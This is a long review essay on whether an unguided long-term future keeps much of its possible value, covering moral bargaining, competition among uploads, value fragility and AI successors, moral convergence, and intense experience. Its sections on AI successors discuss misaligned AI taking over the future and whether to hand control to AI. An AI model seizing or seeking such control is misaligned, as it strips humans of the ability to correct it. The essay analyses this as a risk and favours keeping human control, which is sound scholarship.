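The terms of a deal depend on when it is made. Someone with little wealth cares most about urgent personal needs, but once she has met them, she may want more resources without limit. The person described earlier spends her first 1,000 units on herself and the rest on moral aims. When she has only 10 units, she would give up as many as 100 units of later moral spending to get one more. Once she spends 1,000 units on herself, she would give up only one. People who care about the distant future could therefore get claims to it in exchange for little today, but perhaps not after everyone has become rich.

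Distance is another reason to bargain early. Tomasik estimates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes ours, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre at the speed of light, and their decisions would take as long to travel back. It would also be hard to check whether the inhabitants of distant galaxies were keeping their promises. He thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first self-replicating probes leave. The groups could either assign regions or send out probes with the same agreed mixture of aims everywhere. But an early agreement would last only if the minds that carried it out kept the same goals for billions of years, which he considers very hard to ensure.

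An early deal also reflects the balance of power at the time. Tomasik compares a young moral movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to accept too little now. If it waits and doesn't grow, it may get even less. The same applies to the correct moral view if few people hold it today. An early bargain would secure something for that view while others still ask for little in return, but it might also fix the view's share before most people have had time to consider it.

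## Arguments about futures that nobody steers towards the good

Moral trade can't secure what is really good in an unguided future, because nobody with power wants it. Self-interest or competition might shape such a future, or humanity might hand it to successors, such as AI systems, that have other aims.

Forethought argues that if mostly-great futures are a narrow target, hitting one without aiming at it would be an extraordinary coincidence. But some other force might push the future in the right direction. Sailors who care only about their wages can still reach the right island if the shipowner pays them only for doing their jobs. Flight evolved more than once, although no animal was trying to evolve wings. So for each kind of unguided future, we need to ask what would push it towards the good, and how far.

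### People who want good lives for themselves

The growth of material wealth gives some reason for hope. Very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, yet humanity is far richer than it was a few centuries ago. People who wanted wealth for themselves and their families could get more of it by working together in small groups, national economies and international trade. If future people learn what is really good for them, perhaps they will improve their own lives in the same way until the whole future is mostly great.

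Forethought describes two assumptions that would make this more plausible. The first is that only welfare matters and that it adds up across people. The second, which it calls "meta-ethical hedonism", is that goodness is a property of conscious experiences, and that having a good experience makes people more likely to believe it is good. People who tried many kinds of experience would then tend to settle on the same highly valuable ones, and the result would be much the same as if they had all wanted what was best overall. Forethought sees some merit in both assumptions but doesn't think anyone should be confident in either.

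Even if both are true, self-interested people will pursue only experiences they can have themselves. A bat can't understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and the best experiences may be just as far beyond us. Someone who wants a good life only for herself has no reason to create an alien mind to have those experiences in her place.

She also has little reason to create extra happy people. Suppose ten billion immortal people divide the reachable universe among themselves, and each wants no more than one star can provide. Only about 10^10 of the 10^22 stars benefit anyone, so on a linear view this future keeps at most one part in a trillion of the best future's value. But selfish wants don't have to level off. Some people might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. If everyone were like that,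 every star would go towards somebody's bliss, and the fraction of value kept would depend on how valuable that bliss was compared with the best kind.

On a linear view, how much of the best possible value a self-interested future keeps depends mostly on whether private wants level off. If they do, the future keeps almost nothing, but if they don't, it could keep anything from almost nothing to almost everything.

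On a bounded view with a low ceiling, ten billion excellent lives around ten billion stars could be close to the best possible future. The main danger is then how self-interested people treat others, such as digital servants, who might have bad lives. Very few of these bad lives would be enough to ruin the future on a view that adds up goods and bads separately.

Other gaps don't depend on scale. Nature or beauty might have value that isn't good for anyone. On some egalitarian views, making well-off people better off can make the world worse by increasing inequality. People also might not pursue their own good. Even if pleasure is all that makes a life go well, they may refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing it, and Forethought grants that this could be reasonable. The comparison with wealth is weak here because what is ultimately good for a person isn't obvious in the way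 that the usefulness of money is.

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) contrasts two stories about a good future. In one, people with worthwhile lives bargain for what is best for themselves. In the other, altruists use their influence to make the world good. He values happy people roughly in proportion to their number, and he suspects that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources.

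This has a striking implication. Suppose the altruists make the best possible use of their 1%, and each unit of resources in other hands is worth a fraction *e* as much. The altruists create most of the value only if

0.01 > 0.99 × *e*,

so *e* must be below about 0.0101. The whole future is then worth less than 0.02, and without the altruists it would be worth less than 0.01. If Christiano is right, a purely self-interested future keeps almost nothing on a linear view.

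Christiano gives two reasons for thinking that *e* is small. Self-interest is unlikely to lead people to create as many new people as they could, and it doesn't ensure that new generations will be able to enjoy their lives. Most resources might support automation that experiences nothing, or minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Such minds could pursue their own interests without ever wanting to become happier. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but they don't show that it is a hundredfold. He describes his thinking on this part of the question as mostly "vague hand-waving".

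### Goods that are useful for other purposes

Some things that may be good in themselves are also useful for almost any purpose. Forethought suggests knowledge, life, complex systems, feats of engineering and satisfied preferences as possible examples. Whatever future people want, they will probably need to learn things and build things, so an unguided future would contain some of these goods.

People who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys books because being well-read is useful. Alice will probably end up with far more books, including many that she never reads.

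A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a civilisation has *R* units of resources, spends *k* on knowledge, and spends the rest on some other aim. Knowledge makes this other spending more productive, but with diminishing returns, so that the civilisation achieves

(*R* − *k*) × *k*/(*k* + 1).

The best choice of *k* for its own purposes is √(1 + *R*) − 1. It spends about 0.1% of its resources on knowledge if it has a million units, and about 0.0001% if it has a trillion. If knowledge were the only thing of value, and its value were proportional to the spending on it, a richer civilisation would produce more value but a smaller fraction of what it could have produced.

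If knowledge instead never stops being useful, and productivity stays proportional to *k*, the civilisation spends half its resources on knowledge, however rich it is. This proportionality seems unlikely to last forever, since a civilisation that had invented everything worth inventing would gain little from further research. But different goods may level off at very different points, and preference satisfaction might not level off at all if people keep creating beings with preferences and then satisfying those preferences.

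This argument gives a reason to expect an unguided future to be good in absolute terms, and perhaps very good. The fraction of the best possible future's value that it keeps could be modest if useful goods stay useful at enormous scales, and near zero if they don't. The fraction could be lower still if, on the correct moral view, something useless matters most or one of the useful things is bad.

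### What competition could remove

People might not get to choose the future at all, even for selfish ends. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading in good directions because it has in the past. Evolution took life from unconscious replicators to creatures with minds, language and reason, and culture and technology then brought longer lives and more knowledge.

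Bostrom replies that this record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before intelligent observers evolve. Every observer would still live on one of the other planets and look back on a long history of success. And even if progress up to now was nearly inevitable, it might not continue.

Bostrom describes two futures in which competition removes what we value while technology advances and output grows. Both involve uploads, human minds running as software. In the first, uploads discover that they can buy arithmetic, language skills and even personal decisions from specialised modules more cheaply than they can do the work themselves. Those who keep a whole human-like mind slowly lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be a rich and complicated society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom thinks a mind made of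 silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, but this society would have no minds that matter, and so nobody to benefit from its wealth.

In the other future, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, art, friendship and play have disappeared because they don't help anyone compete. The workers' lives consist of constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

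If value requires conscious beings, the first future is worth about zero. The second is harder to judge, because we need to know how the work feels. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against asking how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families again. We should ask instead whether the worker would enjoy it. If so, a hedonist might think the future worth a good deal, while someone who values friendship and art would still think it had lost almost everything.

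Bostrom argues that competition would produce such creatures, even though it produced us, because present human desires are out of balance with our environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but most men don't want to. Average income has risen partly because people have fewer children than they could support and children take so long to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their number might double within days. Without limits on copying, population could outgrow the economy until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running, with little left to spend on anything that didn't earn back its cost.

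Bostrom doubts that we can rely on play and art surviving because they are useful as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and human music or humour may do something similar. But much of this display exists to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce. They might prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, much as banks look at account statements instead of expensive watches. Some signals that use up resources also have no value in themselves. For example, the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth when their chiefs competed for status.

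Bostrom doesn't claim that either future will happen. His argument depends on the premise that consciousness, or the activities that make life worth living, will put those who have them at a competitive disadvantage, and he says we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve this. If the premise is true and competition continues for long enough, the future keeps almost none of its possible value, but the argument doesn't show any loss if the premise is false.

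### How much a competitive disadvantage costs

Bostrom points out that beings who live good lives could lose a competition without dying out, keeping their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. He still calls this a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported good lives. He is right on a linear view, but on a bounded view with a low ceiling, a surviving group with a few galaxies could be enough to achieve most of the possible value, as long as the others weren't producing bads.

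A group's share of resources can also shrink while its holdings grow. If robots without feelings take 90% of all resources but make the total a thousand times as large, everyone else has a hundred times as much as before.

The loss depends on how much slower the good lives grow, and on how long growth lasts. Suppose two groups start with equal resources around one star. One group puts everything into expansion, while the other spends a little on enjoying life. Each time the first group doubles, the second multiplies by 1.98, which is 1% less. As calculated earlier, going from one star to all the reachable ones takes about 73 doublings. By then, the second group has about 48% as much as the first, or 32% of the total. If it instead multiplies by 1.8 each time, which is 10% less, it ends up with less than 0.05% of the total.

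So a small disadvantage during the expansion would still leave a modest fraction of the value, while a moderate one could leave almost none. The group could avoid even the smaller loss by putting off its enjoyment until the expansion was over. But this assumes that everyone keeps what they have afterwards. If competition continues over stars that somebody already owns, the number of doublings no longer limits the loss.

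Bostrom doubts that property would be secure enough. More productive competitors might rob the others, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. He also thinks values might drift over a very long time, and that each person might leave others to pay for keeping good lives in existence. He considers the possibility that some beings with good lives would survive a war by joining the winning alliance, especially if members could commit permanently. But it would be safer to reach such an alliance without the war.

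His solution is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. A singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds without banning the useful modules. A single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals, and competition between countries would continue. A singleton would again steer the future, at least enough to prevent the worst results of competition.

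### Whether patient people would win

Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion from natural selection. He thinks that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and defend themselves, whatever they eventually want to do. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will first expand as fast as her rival, so that the rival doesn't take all the stars, and create the happy people later.

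He argues that selection has favoured selfish impulses so far because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't choose their children's values. Similarly, a foundation can grow only by hiring new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the people it can hire. If future people can build successors that plan well and keep their makers' values, selection will favour patience instead of selfishness. Patient investors end up richer, and people who care about the future may have more children to influence it.

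Hanson's *On Evolved Values* argues that if people are content to pursue their present values with their present resources, and reproduce less than their rivals, tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour. The altruists in Christiano's story would therefore need to give a lot of attention to growth for as long as growth determines who has influence.

Patient people also aren't necessarily good. Forethought points out that someone could be extremely patient about their own pleasure or a mistaken ideology. And if people make the most important decisions soon, and those decisions last, patient people won't have had time to gain influence. Christiano expects most long-term preferences to be fairly altruistic, partly because people judge the distant future in a more socially responsible way than their own lives. He guesses that a successful bargain among people with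 such preferences would produce a future perhaps ten times worse than the one his own values would choose, but probably not a thousand times worse. Keeping even that modest fraction of the value depends on people who care about the future being broadly right about what would make it good.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, a reader objects that minds with stable values and long-term plans may be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano replies that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it wins some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. He thinks humanity will probably handle the transition, but by "probably" he means more than 50% likely, not 90%.

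*Should we expect the future to be good* is more sceptical of the whole argument. It expresses doubt that people with our values will have an unusually large influence on the future, and that they would succeed in making it go well if they did. The paper argues that there is no principled way to give a precise probability that the future will be good, because the future depends on a vast number of factors that interact in complex ways, many of them unknown. This weakens the case for Christiano's optimism, but it doesn't support the claim that value will be near zero.

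### Successors with slightly different values

An AI with its own aims might take over the future, and if it took over everything, it might be immune to competition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human morality in detail. He thinks many different things matter to humans, and that leaving out just one could make the whole future dull or empty.

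For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that didn't care about contact with reality might spend eternity feeling that it was making discoveries or helping friends, without doing either. One that didn't care about consciousness might make real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them.

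These examples resemble the earlier product model, in which a single factor near zero brings the total value near zero. But as Katja Grace has pointed out, each example is an unusual kind of small difference, because it removes one value completely and keeps the rest. Someone whose dislike of repetition was 10% weaker than ours might still create a varied and wonderful future.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith generalizes the argument. Two sets of values may agree fairly well about ordinary choices because the options are limited. But someone with enormous power can search far more possibilities for the one that scores highest by their own values. The two sets of values may disagree about such extreme possibilities, and the one chosen might be no better by the correct values than one picked at random. People who work on AI call this problem "extremal Goodhart".

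A ruler's values may only partly match the correct ones. Whether this leads to a near-worthless future depends on how the two differ. Suppose the ruler scores every possible use of resources, and these scores have a correlation of *r* with the correct scores. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with the average use counting as zero, the ruler's favourite use is on average worth *r* times as much as the best use, however many uses the ruler searches through.

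Now suppose that the bell curve describes only the logarithm of the true value, with a spread of *s*, as in the earlier lognormal model. If the search is selective enough to find a use *z* standard deviations above the average score, the ruler's favourite use is on average worth the following fraction of the best one:

exp(*s*²(1 − *r*²)/2 − *s* × *z* × (1 − *r*)).

| Correlation | The ruler picks the best of about | Fraction of value, bell curve | Fraction of value, heavy tail with a spread of 3 |
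|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10,000 uses | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 10^23 uses | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 uses | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 10^23 uses | 0.50 | 0.000009 |

So small differences in values don't ruin the future by themselves, but they do if value has a heavy tail and the ruler searches very hard, or if the correlation disappears among the extreme possibilities. This model assumes the correlation stays the same, which may be too optimistic. Carlsmith grants that the general argument is far from airtight, and says we would need to know much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

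Some of the values in Yudkowsky's examples may also be less arbitrary than they seem. Animals that live a long time in changing surroundings need to learn, and boredom keeps them from repeating the same thing. An AI with almost any aim would need accurate beliefs and would gain from exploring. But the problem of useful goods arises here too, because an AI that explores only to find the best option will stop when exploring no longer helps, and it may then repeat that option forever.

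Happiness might also appear as a by-product. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips could build conscious workers, who might enjoy their work but might also suffer. Pain guides behaviour in animals, and an AI indifferent to suffering could use it to make its workers effective if other methods took more resources. On a view that counts suffering heavily, such a future could easily be worse than extinction.

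Whatever pleasure appears this way may be tiny compared with what was possible, because an AI with other aims wouldn't aim at pleasure any more than evolution did. Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) notes that biological life seems to produce pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology could eventually allow. Life on Earth uses only a small fraction of the Sun's energy, and only some of that goes into nervous systems. Eight billion human brains, at about 20 watts each, run on 1.6 × 10^11 watts, while the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, more than 10^15 times as much.

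On a linear view, successors who don't care about the good probably keep almost none of the best possible future's value, provided that by-products create value much less efficiently than deliberate attempts do. Successors who care about something similar to the good might keep a modest fraction or even most of the value, depending on the correlation and the tail.

### Human control and AI control

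Many people who accept the argument from fragility conclude that humans must stay in control. But Carlsmith points out that the argument is usually stated without specifying how much two sets of values must differ for it to apply, so it may apply to most humans too. Some of his friends would be happy with repeated bliss, or with excellent experiences inside a machine. If they still thought so after long reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard them much as he regards an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

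People with very similar views can also want very different futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about what perfect happiness is, like the two hedonists mentioned earlier. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that a person should trust only herself, and only as she is now, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values a little.

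Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would create something much better than paperclips, but he asks what makes the difference. Humans share bodies, genes and upbringings that AI systems don't, and long reflection might bring their values closer together. He calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. If human values are safe because people's selfish wants level off, perhaps AI developers could give their systems wants that level off too.

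Forethought considers three possibilities. Perhaps almost nobody's values converge, even under good conditions. Perhaps humans converge with each other, but not with AI systems or aliens. Or perhaps a reasonably high share of humans, AI systems and aliens converge, because the arguments for the correct view are strong or because good experiences reveal their own goodness. The second possibility gives the clearest reason to prefer human control, but Forethought thinks it is less plausible than many people believe. If the target is very narrow, humans have too little in common to all aim at the same point.

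That seems too quick a reason to be indifferent between humans and AI systems, because convergence comes in degrees. Suppose human rulers' values had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct ones and AI rulers' values had a correlation of 0.5, so that neither group had converged completely. With a heavy tail and a very wide search, humans would keep about 12% of the value and AI systems about a thousandth of 1%. With a bell curve, humans would keep 90% and AI systems 50%. Human control would be better in both cases, but thousands of times better with the heavy tail. If both correlations were close to zero, the choice would hardly matter.

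A total utilitarian has another reason not to favour humans automatically. On this view, minds matter because they are conscious or have preferences, whether they are biological or digital. Humans might also leave most stars unused or use them for their own comfort. So an AI should be compared with humans as they would really act, not with a civilisation of ideal utilitarians.

But even if mistreating a conscious AI would be wrong, giving it control of the universe could still be a terrible mistake. People who think of AI systems as humanity's children may expect them to spread through the galaxy making some strange kind of art, but it is just as reasonable to compare them to companies, which might spread while maximising something like profit. Even if only satisfied preferences matter, an AI that turned everything into paperclips would be just one satisfied mind in a universe that could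 have held vast numbers of them.

An online essay about AI successors proposes a test similar to the earlier gambles. It calls an AI a good successor if giving it control would be better than a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want. In effect, the successor has to keep more than 90% of the value that humans would achieve with such an AI. The test compares the successor with human control, not with the best feasible future, so if humans would achieve only 0.1 of that future's value, a successor that achieves 0.095 would pass.

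The essay suggests that some AI systems could pass, especially any that came about much as we did. If intelligent life evolved on a simulated planet, formed a civilisation and then learned about the real world, it is hard to see why its members would be much worse rulers than we are, unless some detail of our history matters enormously. On a strong version of fragility, such details do matter, but then it is hard to explain why our own history got them right.

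Even someone who expected an AI to do as well as humans would have a reason to delay handing over power. Humans who keep control can study the question for longer and hand over power later if that still seems best, but if they do it now and turn out to be wrong, they probably can't take it back. This argument assumes only that humans would use the extra time to think and might act on what they learned, not that their values are especially good.

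## Observations on moral change, intense experience and giving

The models depend on inputs that nobody can measure directly, such as how many people will come to hold the correct moral view, how much more valuable the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones, and how much wealth people will spend on moral aims. History and people alive today provide some evidence on each, but applying any of it to a civilisation spread across galaxies requires a large extrapolation.

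### Wrongs that a society doesn't notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill note that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social ranks. They blame these wrongs on the moral beliefs of the time, not on a lack of resources, and add that even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. If societies normally fail to recognize their own wrongs, a rich and free future could also have serious flaws that more wealth might not remove.

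Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. He first argues by induction from history that it would be surprising if our generation were the first to get everything right. Almost every society has oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, started unnecessary wars and approved of torture, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were in the right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people.

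Williams isn't a historian, and he says this is largely his own impression. The same history gives some reason for hope, since later generations recognised many of these wrongs and at least partly ended them. It suggests that societies usually have serious blind spots, but not that a civilisation lasting millions of years would keep them.

Williams's other argument uses probability. Suppose we are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices, such as imprisoning as many people as the United States does, is not catastrophically wrong. The chance that none of them is catastrophically wrong is 0.95^15, or about 46%. He thinks the true figure is lower, because a full list would be much longer and we would have more than 5% doubt about some of the practices on it.

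The result depends heavily on how the possible mistakes are related. The chance that we have made none of the 15 is 95% if making one means making them all, but only 25% if making one rules out the rest. Williams expects many of them to exclude each other, since we can't be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But others may share a cause, such as a general failure to care about beings unlike ourselves.

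Farm animals are one of his examples. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people. Forethought estimates that humans slaughter about 200 million chickens every day. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

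Past moral progress may be a poor guide to how we will treat beings that can't or won't speak up for themselves. Forethought notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them. Designers could also build digital minds that never complain.

None of this shows how much of a society's possible value such wrongs destroy. Williams has in mind practices that seriously harm about a million people a year, or something comparably bad. In a country of 300 million, that is one person in 300 each year. On many moral views, then, a society could be committing a catastrophe in his sense and still keep most of its possible value.

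Moorhouse and MacAskill make the stronger claim that, on many moral views, modern society has lost a significant fraction of its potential value. For example, opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, more than 100 times the number of homicides, while people with a cosmopolitan outlook point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases. But a "significant fraction" could mean a third or nearly all. A single flaw makes the product of many factors tiny only if it brings one factor close to zero, and whether past wrongs did so is a moral judgement that historical evidence can't settle.

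### Whether values are converging

Such flaws might disappear if people everywhere were gradually converging on better values. The usual evidence for this is the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since 1981. According to Forethought, it shows that as societies industrialise and then become knowledge-based, their values generally shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" and from "survival" to "self-expression". Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago.

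Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reached a less hopeful conclusion in "Worldwide divergence of values" (*Nature Communications*, 2024). They analysed survey data from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved further apart. Values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

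Both findings can be true. Suppose one country's score for tolerance rises from 50 to 70 while another's rises from 40 to 45. Both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 25. We can't tell from forty years of data whether the slower country will eventually catch up.

Even clear convergence wouldn't show that people were converging on the right values. Modern values shaped us, so it isn't surprising that we approve of the trend towards them. The causes of the trend may also be temporary. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, or because they suit post-industrial economies. Liberal values might lose that economic advantage once human labour no longer has economic value.

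Outside pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

By some standards, the last two centuries have brought moral losses as well as gains. Forethought estimates that if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have more than a billion people. A total utilitarian might consider the absence of those lives an enormous loss, though few other people would.

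People may also agree now because they have done little moral reflection. Forethought compares reflection to walking away from a shared starting point. Two people whose directions differ by 5 degrees are less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws them towards the same destination, but moral truths, if they exist, might do so.

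### Agreement with and without moral truth

Forethought argues that, even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. It reaches the same conclusion with or without moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants.

If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct view may strike most of them as strange or even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it does, people may avoid learning the truth. If it doesn't, they may learn it and not care, like the immortal dictator described earlier. Many people already agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

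If moral realism is false, perhaps what is best from each person's point of view is whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. People are then more likely to be motivated by their conclusions, but they have less reason to reach the same ones. They start with different intuitions, and they also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give to simple theories and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

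Forethought thinks humans have too little in common to all aim at the same very narrow target. But if a future could be mostly great despite moderate disagreement about what is good, shared human preferences might be enough to reach it even if there is no moral truth. The argument that people wouldn't agree even if moral realism is true also depends on a guess about how strange the correct moral view would seem.

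Forethought expects superintelligent AI to correct many of the factual and logical errors behind present moral disagreements. But people may not want to follow their own reflection to its conclusion. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of thought, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight. Forethought suspects that most people today would reject the idea of open-ended moral reflection, expect it not to change their views, or find their ideal selves undesirably alien. Surveys could test this.

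In one of the best replies, a reader in an online discussion of Dichotomy distinguishes people who want to do whatever is best from people who want a particular thing they consider good. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't end their disagreement. But if both want to do what is best and are unsure what that is, each can treat the other's opinion as evidence. Mathematical results called agreement theorems suggest that their degrees of confidence in different moral theories will then converge.

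The best-known of these theorems, by the mathematician Robert Aumann, assumes that people would assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. People who start far apart can come to agree only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a believer gives a moral theory odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour, while a sceptic gives it 1,000 to 1 against. Evidence that favours the theory by a factor of a million moves the believer to a billion to one in favour and the sceptic to 1,000 to 1 in favour, so both are nearly certain. Evidence that favours it by a factor of ten leaves the sceptic at 100 to 1 against.

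So the reply is most convincing if there are moral truths and people can find strong evidence about them. Without such truths, two people who each ask what they would want after ideal reflection are asking different questions, and could give different answers even if they shared everything they know. The commenter also claims only that the resulting futures would be similar, which doesn't make them good. The reply applies only to people who want to do whatever is best, though even a minority of them could matter, because their share of resources affects what they can get in a bargain.

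### How far the most intense experiences exceed the rest

If only conscious experience matters, the value lost in an ordinary future depends partly on how much better the best experiences are than typical ones. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) reports a small survey on this by the Qualia Research Institute. In 2019, the researchers recruited 110 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 13 who were probably bots or hadn't answered seriously.

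The remaining 97 people, aged 21 to 64, described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences and rated them on a slider from 0 to 10. They then wrote how many times as intense the strongest was as the second strongest. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. The researchers got the same median whether they kept nearly all the answers or only the 77 per question that were clear and consistent.

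The survey didn't ask anyone to test the hypothesis directly by comparing their most intense feelings with their mildest, which it says differ at least 100-fold in intensity. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* argues that six or so doublings would cover that range if each step down to the mildest experience were equally large. But the gap between the top two experiences is usually larger than the gaps further down. Under a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, if the strongest experience is typically twice as intense as the second, the second is typically only 1.4 times as intense as the third. Covering a hundredfold range then takes more than 50 experiences. Most adults have had far more than that, so the range remains plausible if the survey answers are accurate.

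The researchers also simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, with intensities drawn from either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal simulations matched the pattern of answers better. But they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the comparison tests the pattern of the ratios, not their size. Their lognormal distribution, with a spread of 1, gives a typical ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.5 between the top two experiences. A typical ratio of 2 requires a spread of about 1.7 if people compare ten experiences, or 3.3 if they compare a thousand. In the earlier model of resource use, a spread of 3 made the average use worth only 0.13% of the 99.99th-percentile use.

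Taken literally, the answers suggest a very heavy tail. But people may exaggerate, misremember or find it hard to put a number on such comparisons, and "twice" may just be a convenient way of saying "a lot more". Respondents' answers were also inconsistent, with 88% on pleasure and 86% on pain writing down a ratio larger than the ratio of their two slider ratings. For example, someone might rate two pains at 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25, but call one twice as bad. The researchers think people may squeeze extreme experiences together near the top of a scale. People might just as easily exaggerate when they write down a ratio, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

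Other evidence for a heavy tail is mostly personal testimony. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that ordinary pleasure and pain scales compress a long tail. He relies partly on personal accounts and on how the creators of pain scales describe their scales. The creator of a scale for insect stings, for example, says that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting.

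The logarithmic pattern mentioned earlier for brightness, loudness and perhaps pleasure, which suggests a thinner tail, is known as the Weber-Fechner law. It says that

*S* = *k* × ln(*I*/*I*₀),

where *S* is the strength of the sensation, *I* is the intensity of the stimulus, *I*₀ is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and *k* is a constant. Multiplying the stimulus by ten always adds the same amount to the sensation. If pleasant stimuli were lognormally distributed and pleasure followed this law, the resulting feelings would follow a bell curve, which has thin tails.

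The logarithm in the Weber-Fechner law depends on an assumption about how to measure feelings. Experiments show that people notice a change when a stimulus grows by a roughly constant percentage. The law follows if each barely noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. But if each step makes the feeling a fixed percentage stronger, lognormal stimuli produce lognormal feelings, and the tail stays heavy.

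*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* gives a related reply, that an increase in pain may be unpleasant even when it is too small to notice. But the paper can't rely on both this reply and its thought experiment, which counts each barely noticeable increase in pain as one unit to argue that a wide range of feeling is real and doesn't just depend on the choice of scale. If people notice only percentage increases, the number of units grows with the logarithm of the pain, and most of the apparent range disappears.

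People's choices about gambles also count against a very heavy tail. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports straw polls in which people generally refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If such choices measure how good a life is, these people's present lives are worth more than half as much as the best possible life. That is hard to believe, and many may have refused simply because they did not want to die.

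Even from perfect data on human experience, we could infer little about other kinds of minds, which might be capable of far more happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this with an evolutionary reason why terrible pain is easier to cause in humans than intense joy. In a few minutes, an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing, but it can't gain anything comparable. Minds with a different origin might therefore feel joys as intense as our worst pains. And if wellbeing includes more than experience, intensity may not be the right thing to measure. For example, if appreciating beauty is good in itself, it isn't clear how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

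### How much billionaires give away

Billionaires' giving is a rough test of the earlier argument that great wealth pushes people towards moral aims. In 2025, Forethought put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, that wealth would earn $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

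The 5% return is an assumption about what billionaires earned. The share of income they gave away would be about 10% with a 3% return and about 4% with an 8% return. In every case, they keep most of their income, even though another few million dollars can hardly change how they live. Forethought also says that people's wealth today correlates very little with the share they give, and that the correlation might even be negative within rich countries.

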